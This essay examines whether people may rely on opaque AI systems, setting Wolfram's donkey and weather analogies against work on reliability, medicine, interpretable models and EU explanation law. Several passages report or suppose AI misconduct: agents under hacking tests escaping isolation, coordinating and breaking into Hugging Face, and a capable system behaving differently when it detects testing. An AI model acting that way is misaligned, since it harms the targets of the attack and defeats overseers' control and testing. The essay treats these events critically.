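An employer can test a model by swapping applicants' names without knowing how the model works. People rely on many things after checking only what those things do. Wolfram thinks people already have plenty of practice at this and will have to treat powerful computational systems the same way.

### Donkeys and the weather

In *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Wolfram says that when people routinely used donkeys as technology, they did not expect to understand how a donkey worked inside. They began to expect this of technology when engineers built machines entirely from parts such as cogs and levers. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he compares a world run by AI systems with the weather. People can forecast some of what will happen, but they should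 expect surprises, perhaps even an AI counterpart of a hurricane or an ice age. He says in Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future* that "we've been there before", because nature also does a lot that people don't understand.

Wolfram also thinks that refusing such systems would mean giving up a great deal. In the 2018 essay, he writes that people can expect to understand systems systematically only if they keep to ones computationally much simpler than their brains. According to Gizmodo, he told the senators that anyone who demands explanations has to give up some of what an AI system could do. In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he says that an AI that does only what people can predict won't be able to do very much.

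His remarks amount to this argument:

1. People have long relied on natural systems they did not understand, and this was often reasonable.
2. So it can be reasonable to rely on a system without understanding it.
3. If people insisted on understanding AI systems, they would lose much of what such systems can do.
4. So people should not insist on it.

The first two claims are hard to deny, but they support the conclusion only if what made it reasonable to rely on donkeys is also true of AI systems. People have kept donkeys for thousands of years, their behavior changes little from one year to the next, and a donkey that refuses to cross a bridge delays one farmer. An AI company, by contrast, may replace its model several times a year, the new model may behave differently in ways nobody intended, and a fault in it can affect millions of users on the same day.

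The weather is a poor example of reliance, because people did not choose it and can't switch it off. Much of their response has been to protect themselves from it, with roofs, dykes and stores of grain, and it has still killed many of them. By contrast, people can decide whether to put an AI system in charge of a power grid.

Wolfram recognises part of this difference. He writes that living things have evolved alongside nature for billions of years, which has given people senses and habits that make nature fairly predictable to them. AI systems are new, so people have no such senses and habits for dealing with them. He suggests arranging civilisation so that surprises from AI systems "don't fundamentally matter" to it. This is sensible, but it would mean not relying on these systems wherever a surprise would matter.

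### What a good record can establish

Philosophers have a more exact account of when people may trust a process they can't follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that researchers can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation even though no human could survey all its steps. It is enough that the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

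- Verification and validation. Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results agree with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. They see whether different models of the same thing lead to the same result.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful simulations.
- The knowledge of experts.

Durán and Formanek say that much of this also applies to other uses of computers, given suitable methods. But scientists usually build a simulation from equations they already understand, so they know a good deal about why it should work. With a trained network, they have to rely more on its results.

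Doboszewski and Elder apply a similar view to pictures of black holes. Astronomers make these by combining signals from radio telescopes around the world, and the data are so sparse that very different pictures fit them. The analysis is also slow; a picture published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for the methods to be interpretable, but they would trust them only where other methods independently check the results. That condition is reasonable but hard to meet when an AI system does something that no other method can do.

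A record without failures supports a definite but limited conclusion about how often a system fails. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.003, this is about 5 percent. So after 1,000 uses without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the system fails less than three times in a thousand. In general, after n uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system that failed three times in a thousand would still fail about 3,000 times a day if it handled a million requests a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, we would need about three million tests without a failure.

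This calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that people keep using it in similar conditions. A new model needs new tests, although experience with its predecessors provides some evidence. Wolfram points out that even if an AI system passes every test, people won't know how it would respond to an earthquake unlike any on record until one happens.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Earlier tests could have shown how often isolated agents stayed within their limits, but not what hundreds of agents would do once they could communicate.

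### Aspirin and asthma

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of the twentieth century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because they have seen them work. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing of results matters more than explanation.

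He also warns that doctors can put too much faith in a plausible theory. In a well-known example from the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

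London's argument supports relying on AI systems that have passed tests as strict as those for drugs. Researchers often test a medical AI system only on old patient records, which can leave a serious fault undetected. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues, describes one such fault. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model with readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

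This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have lost the care that kept them alive. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned similar ones they could not see.

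A randomised trial could have revealed the fault without anyone reading the model, but patients in the trial might have died. Reading the rules was quicker and safer. For a similar reason, drug regulators ask for laboratory and animal studies before a drug's first trial in people.

### What people want an explanation for

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. She thinks people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a system does not discriminate. In her view, they should name that goal, because there may be a better way to reach it than interpretability.

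ProPublica's journalists took this direct route when they investigated COMPAS in 2016. They could not look inside the program, so they compared its scores with what defendants did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Access to the code would not have settled which comparison is the right test of fairness.

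Wolfram agrees with Krishnan on this point. He told the senators that inspecting a system's training data usually reveals no more about bias than studying its behaviour. Withholding a sensitive fact such as ethnicity doesn't help much either, because a network can usually infer it from enough other data. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model never receives applicants' ethnicity, even though the model's decisions depend on it.

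But people can directly test only for problems they have thought of. The employer swaps the names because names are an obvious thing to check. Nobody on the pneumonia project had asked for a test of whether the model treated asthma as good for patients, and they found out that it did because they could read the rules. Krishnan could answer that their real aim was safety and that reading the rules happened to serve it. That seems right, but it makes interpretability a useful means to several aims, including some that people have not yet put into words.

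### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can read directly whenever the stakes are high. She says separate explanations of an opaque model are often unfaithful to it, and that people can usually avoid this problem by using a simple model from the start. Wolfram claims that using a simple model means giving up power, but Rudin thinks this is often untrue.

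Her best-known evidence comes from the same Florida data that ProPublica used. A computer search found these rules for predicting whether somebody will be arrested again within two years:

- Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three previous offences.
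- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which has a questionnaire of more than 130 questions. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also found that a weighted sum of a person's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

A defendant can apply such rules without help. If the court's file wrongly lists four previous offences when he has one, he can see whether the mistake changed the prediction. With COMPAS, he would have to ask somebody to run it again.

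Rudin also gives a reason to expect simple models to do well. When data leave a lot uncertain, many models fit them about equally well, and some of these are likely to be simple. This argument is convincing for arrests, which nobody can predict very accurately from a person's file, but less so for tasks on which complex models are almost always right, because fewer models can match their accuracy.

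Her evidence mainly concerns tables in which every column already means something, such as age, blood pressure or the number of missed payments. Caruana and colleagues also found, with their pneumonia data, that a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and a few for pairs of factors did about as well as much less readable methods. Doctors could see the asthma curve and remove it.

Pictures, sound and text are different, because a single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing by itself. For pictures, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, so a user can see, for example, that a bird's head resembles one in a training image. Her group reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But what counts as a resemblance still depends on a deep network, and people may not see why two patches are alike. No readable model comes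 close to a large language model at writing programs or answering questions about French history. OpenAI's sparse networks have legible circuits but lose some accuracy.

Wolfram's claim about lost power is therefore too general. It fits language models so far. Wolfram wrote in 2024 that guardrails meant to make them predictable typically seem to reduce their power substantially, though he gave no measurements. But a bank or a court that decides from a table of facts may lose little or nothing by choosing a model it can read. Being able to read a model does not guarantee that people will catch its mistakes, however. People who could see how a model priced New York apartments were worse at correcting an absurd price than people who could not.

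### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often rely on a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent.

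Sullivan compares two deep networks. One classifies photographs of skin as showing cancer or not, and doctors already have good evidence that cancerous moles look different from harmless ones. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network may have relied on glasses, grooming or the angle of the camera. The inner workings of the two networks are equally hard to follow. Sullivan thinks that the first can help people understand the world and the second can't, because only the first is backed by good evidence that appearance is connected to what the network predicts.

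This seems right about why the second network teaches us so little. But evidence that moles differ in appearance does not show that a particular network bases its classification on the mole. Researchers later reported that their skin-cancer algorithm was more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, probably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. To rule this out, scientists need evidence about the network as well as about skin. They can get some of it by testing the network on photographs with the rulers cropped out, so they don't need to understand the whole network. Sullivan's argument is also about understanding skin cancer, and a network could help with that while remaining unexplainable in Wolfram's sense.

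### Systems that can act on their own

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks some systems are too powerful for people to rely on their record alone. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that AI systems will be central to the economy and national security, and will act with so much autonomy that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Horvitz and West (2026) also consider ignorance of such powerful systems unacceptable.

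Amodei has a good argument based on the number of failure-free tests needed to show that a system is reliable. Suppose a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and society would accept a risk of one in a million per use. Nobody can run the three million realistic tests needed for an AI system in charge of a power grid before the next version replaces it, and people can't learn from repeated failures if the first is a disaster. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Durán and Formanek could reply that such a system has not been shown to be reliable. Their view would then also be a reason not to use it, so they need not disagree with Amodei about what to do.

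Understanding a system is one way to fill the gap, and limiting what it can do is another. An agent that can't spend money or reach the internet can be relied on with a weaker record than one that can do both. Engineers can enforce such limits without knowing how the agent reaches its decisions, but the limits can fail, as they did at Hugging Face.

Amodei calls for faster research into how AI systems work, but he does not propose to stop using the systems until people understand them. He set Anthropic the goal of being able, by 2027, to reliably detect most problems in its models by looking inside them. Meanwhile, the company has continued to sell more capable models, even though researchers can explain only some of their behaviours. He leaves open how much people should rely on these systems before the research succeeds.

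### What European law requires

In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, Wolfram recalls that the 2019 hearing was partly about whether Congress should consider requiring algorithms to provide explanations. He advised against expecting any useful general explanation of how platforms choose posts and videos. He proposed letting users choose an outside company to rank what they see, or to set constraints such as an equal balance of left-leaning and right-leaning items. Users would have more control but still would not know why a particular video appeared.

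The Ringer (2018) reports another objection, from John Zerilli and colleagues, who ask whether it is fair to demand explanations from algorithms when people have trouble explaining themselves. They suggest telling people more about the data an algorithm uses. They are right that a judge may not know what really led to a sentence, but a higher court can question the judge's reasons. One judge's bad habits also affect only one courtroom, whereas a court system may use the same program for everyone.

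Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check had worked.

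The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

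The Court thus agrees with Wolfram that people can have access to every step of a process and still lack an explanation. It also requires the explanation to be faithful, since it must give the principles "actually applied". Wolfram's wording doesn't include this requirement. But the Court's requirement covers one decision about one person, whereas Wolfram wants people to be able to reason about how the system behaves.

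This difference matters for neural networks because a lender can tell an applicant what would have changed the result without understanding the network. It could change the income in her application, run the network again and tell her that she would have got the loan with another €200 a month. She can use this information, but she can't safely draw further conclusions from it. As in the two-unit network, two changes that each reverse a result may cancel out when made together. If she learns that either a higher income or a longer work contract would have helped, she might wrongly conclude that both together would. It is also debatable whether a list of such changes describes the "principles" a network applied, and the Court said only that this kind of information could be sufficient.

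Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that organisations make on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and lending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human official makes the final choice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

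The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for this right. Shortly before then, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For the uses that Article 86 covers, the new date is December 2, 2027. People probably can't count on using Article 86 before then, because it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Lawyers could still argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties.

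Article 86 requires even less insight into the system than the Court does. A university might tell a rejected applicant that software scored her application, that an admissions officer gave the score about as much weight as her interview, and that her low mathematics mark was the main reason for the rejection. She would know what part the software played, even if neither she nor the university knew how it arrived at the score.
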